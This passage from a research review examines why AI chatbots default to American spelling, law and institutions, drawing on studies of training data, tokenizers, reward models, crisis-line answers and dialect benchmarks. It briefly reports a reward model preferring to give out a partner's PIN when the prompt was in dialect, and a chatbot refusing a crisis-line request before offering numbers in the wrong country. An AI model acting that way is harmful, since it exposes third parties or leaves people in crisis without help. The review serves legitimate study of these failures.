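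A single "try to" in a chatbot's reply is no evidence of an American default, since British writers also choose it over "try and" 70% of the time. Detecting a difference would take hundreds of replies. DiAlign uses phrase frequencies, which suit such differences better than a checklist, but its results don't show how much of the American score comes from grammar.

The models also seemed less accurate about grammar than about vocabulary. In tests on the same website, they rated how normal certain constructions are in each country. For "try and", the correlation with the corpus was 0.86 for GPT-4o's ratings but only 0.45 for Gemini's. Gemini also rated "stop him leaving" as more normal in the United States than in Britain, when the reverse is true. A model that makes this mistake could use the American construction even when asked to write British English.

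### Idioms and stock phrases

American English has many idioms from sport and business, such as "touch base" and "ballpark figure". If a model used them often, its writing could sound American even with British spelling. A search found no published count of such idioms in model output, so it is unclear how far the default extends to idioms.

The closest available evidence concerns the stock phrase "a testament to the". In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 13 models the first 500 words of each of 500 British texts and collected their continuations, telling the chat models to continue "in the same manner and style". The phrase appeared 163 times per million words in the continuations and never in the human texts.

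The human collection has only about a million words, so finding no examples in it doesn't prove that British writers avoid the phrase. The shorter "testament to" gives a safer comparison. It appeared 222 times per million words in the models' writing and 7 times per million in the human texts, so the models used it about thirty times as often.

These figures don't show that the phrase is American. Milička and colleagues found it in chat models from several companies, but it was rare or absent in models that had only been pretrained. They suggest that companies often post-train models on text that other models wrote, which would let such formulas spread between models. A British reader who finds a chatbot's prose foreign may therefore be noticing a chatbot habit that is just as foreign to Americans. Studies that compare model output only with British writing can't tell chatbot habits from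 American ones, and would also need American writing of the same kind.

Milička and colleagues have made their collection free to download. It covers models up to GPT-4.5, from early 2025, and includes many kinds of writing, so researchers could use it to count American idioms after a British opening.

### Englishes outside the two-way scale

DiAlign places every text somewhere between American and British English, even if the text is in neither. An Indian English phrase such as "prepone the meeting" would probably not affect the label, because it is rare or absent in both the American and the British books. The label would depend on the rest of the text.

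Other varieties of English are sometimes closer to American than to British usage. In the web corpus, Indian writers use "try and" 15% of the time, the same as Americans, and leave out "from" in "stop him from leaving" 17% of the time, close to the American 14%. A model that switched from American to British usage on these two points would move away from Indian usage.

Nayeem and Rafiei explain that adapting the method to compare American and Indian English would require replacing the British books with a large collection of Indian text, for example from news organizations and institutional websites. They tested only American and British English.

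The best evidence on other varieties again comes from Fleisig and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5. The model's replies to Indian writers contained 16% as many distinctive features of Indian English as the writers' own messages. The figure was 13% for Nigerian English, 10% for Kenyan English, and between 2% and 4% for Irish, African American, Scottish, Singaporean and Jamaican English. Most of the features that remained were words the model repeated from the message, such as "craic" or "Hogmanay". GPT-3.5 never introduced a feature of any of these eight varieties on its own.

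The gap between these figures and the 78% for American English comes partly from the choice of features. Almost any page of standard English contains a verb like "swims", but an Irish person can write a whole letter without a construction like "I do be living in Cork". It is fairer to compare the replies with the letters in the same variety. The Irish letters contained 26 distinctive features, and the replies to them contained one. Formality may explain some of that loss, since a polite reply to a stranger would probably contain fewer local forms than a letter to a friend, whoever wrote it.

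## Where the default comes from

Developers in six countries have built models whose English is about equally American, so the cause is probably something the models share, such as much of the web text they learn from. But developers also choose how to cut text into tokens, which answers to reward and what to put in a settings menu, and any of these choices could favor American forms. Nayeem and Rafiei looked for an American advantage in training data, in tokens and in the probabilities that models give to words.

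### The text that models learn from

Nayeem and Rafiei counted the words on their list of American and British pairs in six public collections of pretraining text and calculated the American share for each pair. A collection with 75 uses of "color" and 25 of "colour" would have a share of 75%. Across the spelling pairs, the share ran from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. The other four collections, which consist largely of web pages, fell between 75% and 77%. The share was lower for vocabulary pairs such as "elevator" and "lift", at 61% to 75%.

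American forms are therefore heavily overrepresented relative to the world's English users, but much less so relative to native speakers.

Counts of single words are rough because many words have more than one use. "Program" counts as American even when a British programmer uses it for software, and "lift" counts as British even when an American writes about lifting a box. Nayeem and Rafiei dropped "mail" and "post" from one dataset because "post" there usually meant an online post. Still, DiAlign, which scores phrases, gave a similar result for the same six collections.

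American forms are also more common in post-training data. Nayeem and Rafiei found 28.9 million words from their list in 21 public datasets, and 76.17% of them were American. Across the datasets, the American share ranges from 65% in a set of instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks to 90% in WizardLM Evol-Instruct, which a language model wrote.

Safety preferences, which record which of two answers is safer, have the highest share of any type of data, at 86.86%. But this category contains only one dataset, from Peking University, with less than 1% of the words counted, so it is poor evidence that safety training in general is especially American.

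The overall figure of 76.17% depends heavily on common words and large datasets, and one dataset supplies over a third of the words. When each spelling pair and each dataset counts equally, the American share in post-training data is 89%, compared with 78% in the pretraining collections. One possible reason is that earlier models wrote many of the post-training examples, which would let the default pass from one model to the next. The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI's models wrote the Alpaca and UltraChat datasets, which are 85% and 84% American, but volunteers wrote most of OpenAssistant, which is 83% American. Leading companies don't publish all their training data, so public datasets are only a rough guide to what their models were trained on.

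Developers also filter pretraining text to remove pages that look offensive or badly written, which can also remove text in a particular variety of English. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured this for African American English. In collections not limited to educational text, a classifier assigned between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents to the variety. Even those figures may be too high, because native speakers who checked a sample from C4, a large collection of web pages, found no features of African American English in more than half of the texts.

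The makers of C4 removed pages that contained any word on a block list. Deas and colleagues calculated that this removed about 8% of the collection but 37% of the documents classed as African American English. They also tested 16 automatic filters, and 13 were more likely to discard African American English than mainstream white American English.

Filtering therefore helps explain why models write standard American English rather than another American variety. It may not explain why they write "color" rather than "colour", since Deas and colleagues did not test the filters on British or Indian text.

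### Cutting words into tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes (roughly, single letters) and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. It stops when it has as many different tokens as the developer wants. Common words end up as one token, while rarer ones stay in pieces. For example, "doing" might be a single token while "doin" becomes "do" and "in" (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025, *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*). If most of the sample is American, British forms should end up in more pieces.

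Nayeem and Rafiei found that eight of the nine tokenizers they tested used fewer tokens for American spellings than for British ones. The exception was the tokenizer of Velvet, an Italian model, where the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses an average of 2.65 tokens for the American spelling of a word and 2.77 for the British spelling. The gap is larger for vocabulary pairs, where the American word averages 2.21 tokens and the British word 2.57.

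The gap adds slightly to the token count of British text, but only where a word differs. If a 1,000-word letter contains 20 British spellings and five British vocabulary words, GPT-4o's averages imply 20 × 0.12 + 5 × 0.36, or about four extra tokens, in a letter of perhaps 1,300 tokens. The real number is probably lower, since the averages include many rare words that any tokenizer would split.

Tokenization could matter more if it changes which word a model chooses. Tokenizers add tokens to their vocabulary one at a time, so *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) could compare words that had only just received their own token with words that had only just missed out. In models with 850 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), having its own token made a word about 2.7 times as probable. If two spellings were otherwise equally likely, that would turn an even split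 into 73% to 27%. This would favor the American spelling only where it is a single token and the British one is not, and Nayeem and Rafiei's averages don't show how many common pairs are like that.

Developers sometimes reuse another company's tokenizer. StableLM 2 comes from a British company, Stability AI, but its tokenizer divides every word on Nayeem and Rafiei's list exactly as GPT-4's does. The two tokenizers also give each of the 100,256 tokens in their shared base vocabulary the same ID number, which could hardly be a coincidence. So a British company adopted an American company's way of dividing English words, including British ones.

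However, tokenizer reuse can't be the main cause of the default. DeepSeek and Mistral have their own tokenizers, and their models write about as much American English as StableLM 2. Velvet does too, and its tokenizer gives American spelling no advantage, though it uses fewer tokens for American vocabulary.

### Probabilities before and after post-training

A model may assign a higher probability to one spelling even if both have the same number of tokens. To test for this, Nayeem and Rafiei wrote pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", and kept only the pairs with equal token counts. They then calculated each sentence's loss per token, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to each token in turn. A higher loss means the model assigned the sentence a lower probability.

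They ran the test on five families of fairly small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, before and after post-training. The table gives the loss for the British sentence minus the loss for the American one.

| Model family | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.226 | 0.340 |
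| Falcon3 7B | 0.303 | 0.420 |

These gaps are larger than they look because they are averaged over all the tokens in a sentence. In a six-token sentence, a gap of 0.189 per token adds up to 1.13, which makes the American version e^1.13, or about 3.1, times as likely as the British one. Llama's gap of 0.264 after post-training makes the American version about 4.9 times as likely.

The British sentence had the higher loss in every pair and every model. This uniformity is surprising because the full list labels "aesthetic" as British and "esthetic" as American, although most Americans write "aesthetic". Nayeem and Rafiei used only "core-quality" spelling pairs for this test, which may have removed such cases. The sentences are also artificial, and a real letter would usually contain other clues to the writer's variety of English.

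Such clues don't always change a model's preference. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured the probabilities six models gave to two continuations of a passage, one in Standard American English and one in African American English. The standard continuation was more predictable for all six, even after a passage in African American English. Results were more mixed when the models had to pick a continuation from a list. After a passage in African American English, Gemma 3 picked the matching continuation 63.4% of the time.

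In Nayeem and Rafiei's test, the models preferred American spelling before they had any post-training, so post-training can't be the only cause. But the preference was stronger afterwards in all five model families. One explanation is that post-training data are more American than pretraining data. Another is that post-training strengthens models' existing preferences in general, including those in spelling.

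In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this general effect in OLMo 3, an open model whose developer releases a copy from each stage of training. They gave it 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each, and counted it as biased on a request if more than 65% of its replies gave the same answer. It was biased on 17.8% of requests after pretraining and on 51.5% by the end of post-training.

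Vo and colleagues then put each request into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The share of requests on which the same answer still dominated rose much less, from 9.8% to 12.6%. They did not test spelling. If the preference for "color" is similarly stable across situations, it probably comes mostly from pretraining, and post-training only strengthens it.

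### What reward models prefer

Post-training often uses a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. The main model learns to write answers that score well. If the reward model gave lower scores to answers in a particular variety of English, the main model would learn to avoid that variety.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American English. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They used rules to rewrite the items in African American English, first changing the grammar and then respelling words to reflect pronunciation.

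The reward models' accuracy at picking the better answer fell by an average of four percentage points on the rewritten items, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave out a PIN when the prompt was rewritten as "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in the standard variety than to the rewritten versions of the same answers, even when the prompt was in African American English. A main model trained on these scores would learn to answer in the standard variety no matter which variety the user wrote in.

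The results were less clear for real writing. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 texts by speakers of African American English, mostly tweets, alongside human-written standard versions. Six reward models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the originals higher, and two showed no significant difference. Some of the bias in the main test may therefore come from lower scores for awkward text, since speakers had rated text from the respelling rules as only moderately natural. But the tweets were not a good test either, because they had no prompts and looked little like the chatbot answers that reward models are trained to score.

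Reward models are therefore a plausible reason chatbots avoid non-standard varieties. They would explain the preference for American over British English only if they also scored "color" above "colour", which Mire and colleagues did not test. In an earlier study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found that training on people's preferences created disparities between English dialects, so its effects are not limited to African American English.

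### Menus and regional settings

The "English (US)" setting that Nayeem and Rafiei noticed in ChatGPT and Claude could contribute to the default if the app passes it on to the model. The companies' help pages offer little evidence for this. According to OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT matches the language of the browser or device. The page's list of supported languages includes no regional variety of English, and "English (United States)" appears on the page only in a picture of Chrome's settings.

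Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists a single "English" but separate options for the Spanish of Spain and of Latin America. Claude replies in the language the user writes in, whatever the setting. Google's *Change Gemini's language* describes a similar system, in which the setting affects menus and voice input but Gemini can answer typed messages in any supported language. *How can I change my language settings?*, from the French company Mistral, also lists plain "English".

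None of these pages explains whether the setting affects spelling. But the default doesn't require a menu, because models such as Llama and Falcon, which developers can download and run without one, also wrote mostly American English. The lack of an "English (UK)" option matters more, because a user in Leeds who looks for it may assume that the choice isn't available.

Until December 2024, people outside the United States could use Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, only if they set their device and Siri to US English, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Officially Launching Today in the UK* (2024). Apple then added local versions of English for six countries, including Britain and South Africa. In February 2025, it announced versions for Singapore and India (Apple, 2025).

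### Separating the causes

The default most likely comes mainly from pretraining data. Models with different tokenizers and developers share it, and the preference for American spelling is already present when pretraining ends.

But the share of American text does not easily explain why GPT-3.5 answered British letters in American spelling. The text around "colour" usually has British spelling, so a model that only imitated its pretraining text should have kept to British spelling more often. Post-training is a plausible explanation, because a model could learn to ignore the user's spelling if nearly all the example answers were American regardless of the prompt.

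No controlled experiment has separated these causes. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that their results only describe a pattern, and that finding the cause would require retraining with rebalanced data, replacing the tokenizer or matching the post-training. Painter and colleagues showed that retraining existing models on dialect text can move them away from the default, but their work doesn't identify what produced it.

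A suitable experiment would train small models that differ in one factor at a time. To vary the pretraining data, researchers could respell the same text so that American forms make up 75% of it in one version and 50% in another. *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* (2023) did something similar on a smaller scale. It respelled sentences from a British corpus to make nearly a million training sentences, half consistently American and half consistently British, and trained Google's T5 model further on them. The aim was to make T5's spelling more consistent, not to find the source of a default. Respelling keeps the subject matter the same but can test only spelling. Testing vocabulary and idiom would require American and British texts on matching topics.

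To vary the tokenizer, researchers could build one from mostly American text and another from a balanced sample. Wegmann and colleagues have already trained small models that differ only in their tokenizers, each in less than 15 hours of processor time. Their models only classify text, so the experiment would need small models that generate it.

In post-training, the same pretrained model could learn from the same answers, with the same ratings, in either American or British spelling. The choice of examples can matter more than the training method. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that one version of OLMo 3 acquired an unrelated bias while learning from preferences between chat answers. Another version, which went through the same stages with preferences between pieces of reasoning, did not acquire it.

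Two versions of each ingredient would make eight models. Researchers would need all eight because the ingredients may interact. For example, British spelling in post-training might be enough to change the default after balanced pretraining but not after mostly American pretraining. The researchers would give each model neutral questions and British letters before and after post-training, and count the American forms in its replies. If the spelling of the post-training examples determined the result, a company could change the default without repeating pretraining, which is usually the most expensive stage.

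## American law, institutions and measures as the assumed setting

A model can use British spellings such as "labour" and "programme" throughout an answer and still describe US law. Suppose a woman in Cork loses her job and asks a chatbot about unemployment insurance, and it replies, in British spelling, that she should file a claim with the state. An American would take "the state" to mean a US state such as Ohio, but in Ireland "the State" usually means the national government, so she might not notice that the advice is American.

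*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a magazine report about Canadian accountants who had to correct AI advice that applied American tax rules to their clients. Anecdotes can't show how common the problem is, so Wang and Suresh measured which country's rules models use when a question names no country.

### Questions that name no country

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures", and removed the names of countries, laws and agencies. They gave each prompt to seven models in English and in Mandarin Chinese. Four models were from American companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B) and three were from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B).

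They ran every prompt with no system prompt, with an instruction to "a helpful assistant" to be direct and concise, and with an instruction to give a single best answer. This produced 2,520 answers (60 × 7 × 2 × 3). A bilingual annotator labeled them by hand without knowing which model wrote each one. An answer counted as American if it relied on American rules alone, whether it named the country or only mentioned a body such as the IRS, the federal tax agency. A second person relabeled 150 answers and agreed with the first annotator on 83.3%.

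The table gives the percentage of answers that used each country's rules. It omits the "helpful assistant" prompt because that prompt barely changed how often English questions got American answers.

| System prompt | Developers | Question | US | China | Another single place | Several countries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
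| None | American | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| None | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| One answer | American | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| One answer | American | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| One answer | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| One answer | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

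With no system prompt, the American companies' models used American rules for 29.2% of English questions. Otherwise they mostly compared countries or stayed general, which is reasonable when the question gives no location. But when they settled on one country, it was the United States 95.9% of the time. This preference was much more visible when models had to give a single answer. All seven models together then chose the United States for 74.5% of English questions, and the Chinese companies' models did so more often than the American ones.

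The default also depends on the language of the question. Questions in Chinese often got answers based on Chinese rules and almost never American ones, even from American companies' models. A Chinese speaker in California who asks about income tax in Chinese may therefore get China's tax brackets. With no system prompt, the seven models together used Chinese rules for 51% of questions in Chinese but American rules for only 24% of those in English. Wang and Suresh suggest this is because English text about institutions covers a wider mix of countries, though their experiment can't confirm it.

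Models from the same country also differed. Across the three system prompts, GPT-5.4 gave American answers to 25.0% of English questions and Gemini 3 Flash to 53.9%.

These figures may overstate the problem for two reasons. An answer that opened with "In the United States" counted as American, although it would mislead nobody. The English prompts were also not quite neutral, since two spell "labor" the American way and others use American terms such as "public transportation". But the figures may also understate the problem, because the prompts were bare phrases, which naturally lead to a general overview. Someone who asks "How long do I have to appeal?" wants a number, and a model may be more likely to pick a country so that it can give one.

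### Real questions to chatbots

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots and checked models' answers for several faults, including unprompted American framing.

The scorer first checks the question for clues to the country. The name of an American state or a W-2 tax form points to the United States, and "NHS" points to Britain. If the question has no such clue, the scorer checks the answer for American agencies, dollar amounts or legal concepts, such as at-will employment, that the model presents as if they applied everywhere. The answer fails if it includes any of these without saying that the information is American or telling the user to check local rules. In one published example, someone asks whether government agencies hire appraisal trainees, and the model recommends the IRS and the federal jobs website.

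Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored the answers, and the table gives the percentage that failed. Factual questions have a single checkable answer, and analytical ones call for advice or judgment.

| Model | Factual, no web search | Factual, web search | Analytical, no web search | Analytical, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 9.1 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
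| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 12.0 | – | 10.2 | – |

These rates are lower than Wang and Suresh's 29.2%, but the two studies count different things. Many of the real questions concerned subjects such as relationships or nutrition, where a country's institutions seldom come up. An American answer could also pass if it was identified as American.

Web search made the framing more American for two of the three models that had it, and Claude's failure rate roughly doubled. This may be because English searches return many American pages. Ceron and colleagues tested only whether search reduced failures, which it did for Gemini, so they give no significance test for the increases.

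The rates are uncertain because people found this fault hard to recognize. Two human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Discussion raised it to 0.40, still the lowest of any criterion. Another published example is an answer about making money that suggests DoorDash and Craigslist, and it's unclear whether that assumes an American setting or just names well-known apps. GPT-5.4 mini matched the human labels on 83% of 31 examples, but it belongs to the same family as the best-scoring model and might miss framing that the two share.

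### Currencies and measures

The evidence on units is more reassuring. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) put questions in English to seven open models, mostly from 2024, asking for figures without specifying units.

The models gave national income per person for 148 countries in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17% of the time. This is weak evidence of an American default, because economists usually publish such figures in dollars to compare countries. The models gave food prices per kilogram for every country that uses kilograms and per pound for the United States. They always gave distances between cities in Germany, Russia, China and Japan in kilometers, but they used miles between American cities only 73% of the time and sometimes used kilometers there too.

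Each of these questions named a place, and the units in the answers mostly matched that place. Questions about an oven temperature or a person's weight usually don't name one, and Bui and colleagues did not test questions like that.

Asking a model to use a unit other than the usual one can make its answer less accurate. Bui and colleagues scored each model as 100 minus its average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%. For food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 with kilograms and 29 with pounds. The largest models avoided most of this loss when prompted to reason step by step, but their answers were longer and cost more to produce. A figure in Eritrean nakfa could cost up to 300% more than the same figure in dollars.

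### Spelling as a clue to the country

A model could take "labour" in a question as a sign that the user is not American. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) tested a similar inference in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*. Their opening example is "What color is a football?", where the spelling suggests that the user is American and so means a brown ball. They assembled 1,650 questions with different American and British answers, and wrote each one in both varieties of English, using pairs such as "color" and "colour" or "metro" and "tube".

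All seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, gave significantly different answers to the two versions. The average similarity between paired answers was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 means identical. This score measures only how much two answers differ, so it doesn't show whether the British wording led to the British answer. "Tube" is also a much stronger hint of London than "colour" is of any particular place.

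No published test seems to have varied British or Indian spelling and recorded whose law the model assumed. Wang and Suresh's prompts would suit one, since researchers could turn them into full questions and write each in American, British and Indian English. Even a model that noticed every British spelling couldn't tell Leeds from Lagos or Delhi by spelling alone, so "labour" is a better reason to ask for the country than to guess it. (A model that changes its recommendations with the user's dialect raises a separate worry about how it judges the speaker.)

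### Crisis lines

Assuming the wrong country matters most in an emergency. *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* (The Verge, December 2025) describes how Hart, a reporter in London, told several chatbots that he was thinking of hurting himself and asked for a crisis line. ChatGPT and Gemini gave British services straight away. Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI gave American ones, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI first refused, then offered numbers in Florida when he reworded the request. Meta blamed a technical error and fixed it.

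This was one reporter's informal test, and the products have probably changed since. Claude and Meta AI could both identify Hart's location when he asked them to, so a lack of information does not explain the American numbers.

A research team in Wrocław tested 29 chatbots with messages that followed a standard scale of suicide risk, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. Scienceline reported that 18 of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care first gave numbers for another country. Wojciech Pichowicz, who led the study, told Science in Poland that many listed American numbers when the user gave no location. Even after the user entered a country, only slightly more than half gave the right number. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how models handle mental health crises, gives a reply to someone with suicidal thoughts the top score only if it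 offers resources suited to the person's age and location.

### Naming the country or asking for it

If the chatbot tells the woman in Cork to claim from the state and expect up to 26 weeks of payments, it has given her the usual American rules without saying so. If it added "In the United States", she still couldn't use the answer, but she would know that it may not apply to her and that she should ask again. The chatbot could also ask which country she is in, which would delay the answer but could lead to the Irish rules on social insurance contributions.

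An answer that mentions no American institutions can still be unsafe. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. The reply "You generally have 30 days" names no country, but it presents an invented deadline as universal. A better reply offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks for the tenant's location and the date of notice before stating any deadline. Because the tenant gets some help at once, having to answer these questions is less of a burden.

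Wang and Suresh warn that frequent clarifying questions make conversations tiresome and may burden newcomers who don't yet know a country's official terms. Long comparisons of several countries are also hard to read.

Suppose that 80% of the people who ask a question in English need the American answer. If a model gives that answer without saying that it is American, it fails one person in five, while a clarifying question delays all five. Asking is therefore better, roughly, if a wrong answer is more than five times as bad as an extra question. That is surely true of a deadline for claiming benefits, but probably not of a recipe in Fahrenheit, where the model could more easily give both temperatures.

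Models would not often need to ask which country a user is in. In the chatbot logs that Ceron and colleagues analyzed, only about 2.3% of information-seeking questions were legal and 7.4% were economic or financial, and some of those would already name a place. An app that knows the user's rough location could also say "Assuming you're in Ireland" and then answer. Irish rules would sometimes be the wrong ones, for example for a student in Dublin filing a tax return in India, but the student could see the assumption and correct it.

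Even when a model applies the law of the right country, it can get that law wrong. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models from late 2024 the same 100 everyday legal problems, set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers checked the law that each model cited and found errors in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were minor, such as a wrong subsection, but the share of answers with major errors rose even more steeply, from 24% for Los Angeles to 37% for London and 46% for Sydney. The problems came from an online forum for legal advice, and may fit American law better if most of the people who post there are American. Still, the models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times and made an error every time, so a tenant in Sydney could have received bad advice even after answering a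 clarifying question about where they lived.

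## How well models understand other varieties of English

A model can misinterpret a message from a user in Sydney or Lagos even when it has the user's location. To measure how often this happens, researchers give a model the same questions in Standard American English and in another variety, then compare the scores. If the two versions mean the same thing, any reliable difference in score comes from the wording.

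### How researchers make the tests

Most of these tests start from benchmarks, which are collections of questions with known answers. Researchers can use rules, a language model or human writers to rewrite each question in another variety of English.

The best-known set of rules is *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), the library that Painter and colleagues used to insert features from the eWAVE atlas. It applies common features more often than rare ones. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "She is always studying". One rule for African American English drops "is" to produce "She always studying", and another then adds the "be" that marks habitual actions to produce "She always be studying". Native speakers vetted the rules, and *Multi-VALUE* reports that scores on text converted by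 the rules predict scores on text translated by people.

Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *EnDive*, gave GPT-4o three example sentences from the atlas for each variety and asked it to rewrite whole questions in that variety. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-EnV*, used GPT-4 to write step-by-step instructions for each feature in the atlas, a second model to apply them, and a third to check that the meaning had not changed.

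Hiring people to rewrite test questions in another variety is the most expensive method. Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 questions about programming, mathematics, logic and planning for a test called ReDial (*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, 2024). The speakers checked one another's versions to see whether they sounded natural. People who did not speak the variety then checked that no essential information was missing.

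### Small losses on exam questions

Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to rewrite three benchmarks in six varieties of English, but left the answer options in Standard American English. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, SciQ contains science exam questions, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from accounting to religion. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini.

The largest drop in accuracy in the main results is 21.6 percentage points, for Gemma 2B on MMLU in Singaporean English. But those results include only questions that the model answered correctly in American English, so the American score is always 100% and the score in any other variety can't be higher. Questions that the model got wrong in American English but right in Singaporean English are left out.

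For Gemma 2B on MMLU, this choice accounts for the entire loss. Across all the rewritten questions, the model scored 34.1% in both American and Singaporean English. In Singaporean English, it lost about 850 correct answers and gained about as many. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a model that often guesses will change many of its answers whenever the wording changes.

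GPT-4o mini answered more questions correctly, so its results are more informative. The table gives the percentage-point change in its score on all questions and on only those it answered correctly in American English.

| Variety | BoolQ, all | BoolQ, already correct | SciQ, all | SciQ, already correct | MMLU, all | MMLU, already correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | −0.4 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
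| Appalachian English | −1.3 | −3.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −5.1 |
| Southern English | −1.8 | −4.6 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −7.3 |
| African American English | −1.8 | −4.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −1.8 | −7.4 |
| Indian English | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −2.6 | −9.1 |
| Singaporean English | −3.1 | −7.6 | −1.6 | −2.6 | −2.8 | −11.2 |

Over all questions, GPT-4o mini never lost more than 3.1 points, and the largest loss for any of the three models was 5.6 points, for Mistral 7B on BoolQ in Singaporean English. The ranking of varieties partly reflects how much the rules changed the questions. The rules altered nearly every BoolQ question for Singaporean English but only 39% for Chicano English.

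The larger figures measure how often a model stops answering a question correctly when the wording changes, which a user might care about. But rewording a question within American English would also change some answers, and the figures don't separate that instability from trouble with dialect.

Some features lowered scores more than others. Using "it" for "there", as in "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", lowered them by 3.1 points on the questions where it applied. GPT-4o mini changed its answer to that question from no to yes. The mistake is understandable, since "is it" normally means something else in Standard American English. The model made the same change when "can you drive with a beer in texas" became "can y'all drive with a beer in texas", which is harder to excuse.

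Lee and colleagues found similarly small losses in larger models. They rewrote six benchmarks in 18 regional varieties and tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 89.3% on the original MMLU and an average of 87.3% across the varieties. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 96.4% to 94.2%. One DeepSeek model did slightly better on the rewritten MMLU than on the original. The paper's headline loss of 46.3% is for learner English.

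The exception was WinoGrande, on which every model lost between 9 and 12 points. In this benchmark, a model has to choose which of two people or things fills a gap in a sentence. The answer depends on exact wording, so a careless rewrite can remove the clue. The model that checked for changes of meaning had a precision of 83.6% against human judgments, so roughly one in six of the rewrites it accepted no longer meant the same thing. Some of the lost points may therefore come from questions whose meaning changed in the rewriting.

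Gupta and colleagues report much larger losses on some tasks and little or none on others. They tested five models on 12 benchmarks in five varieties of English. DeepSeek-V3's score on GSM8K fell from 89.5% in American English to 60.9% in African American English, and its score on a set of pronoun puzzles fell from 81.7% to 54.8%. Its score fell about one point on BoolQ and rose slightly on COPA, which tests cause and effect. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step, its loss on GSM8K shrank from 29 points to 6.

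They also discarded rewrites that stayed close to the original, to make the test harder, which left only 26 of the 164 problems in one programming benchmark for African American English. The results therefore apply to heavily rewritten questions, and a typical question from a speaker of one of these varieties might be much closer to the American version.

### Questions rewritten by speakers

The human-written test shows a clearer gap. Lin and colleagues tested 13 models in late 2024, and all scored lower in African American English. The average score fell from 59.7% to 52.9%, and the difference was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. The table gives results for eight of the models, given the question without extra instructions.

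| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.1% | 46.0% | −7.2 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | −6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | −11.6 |
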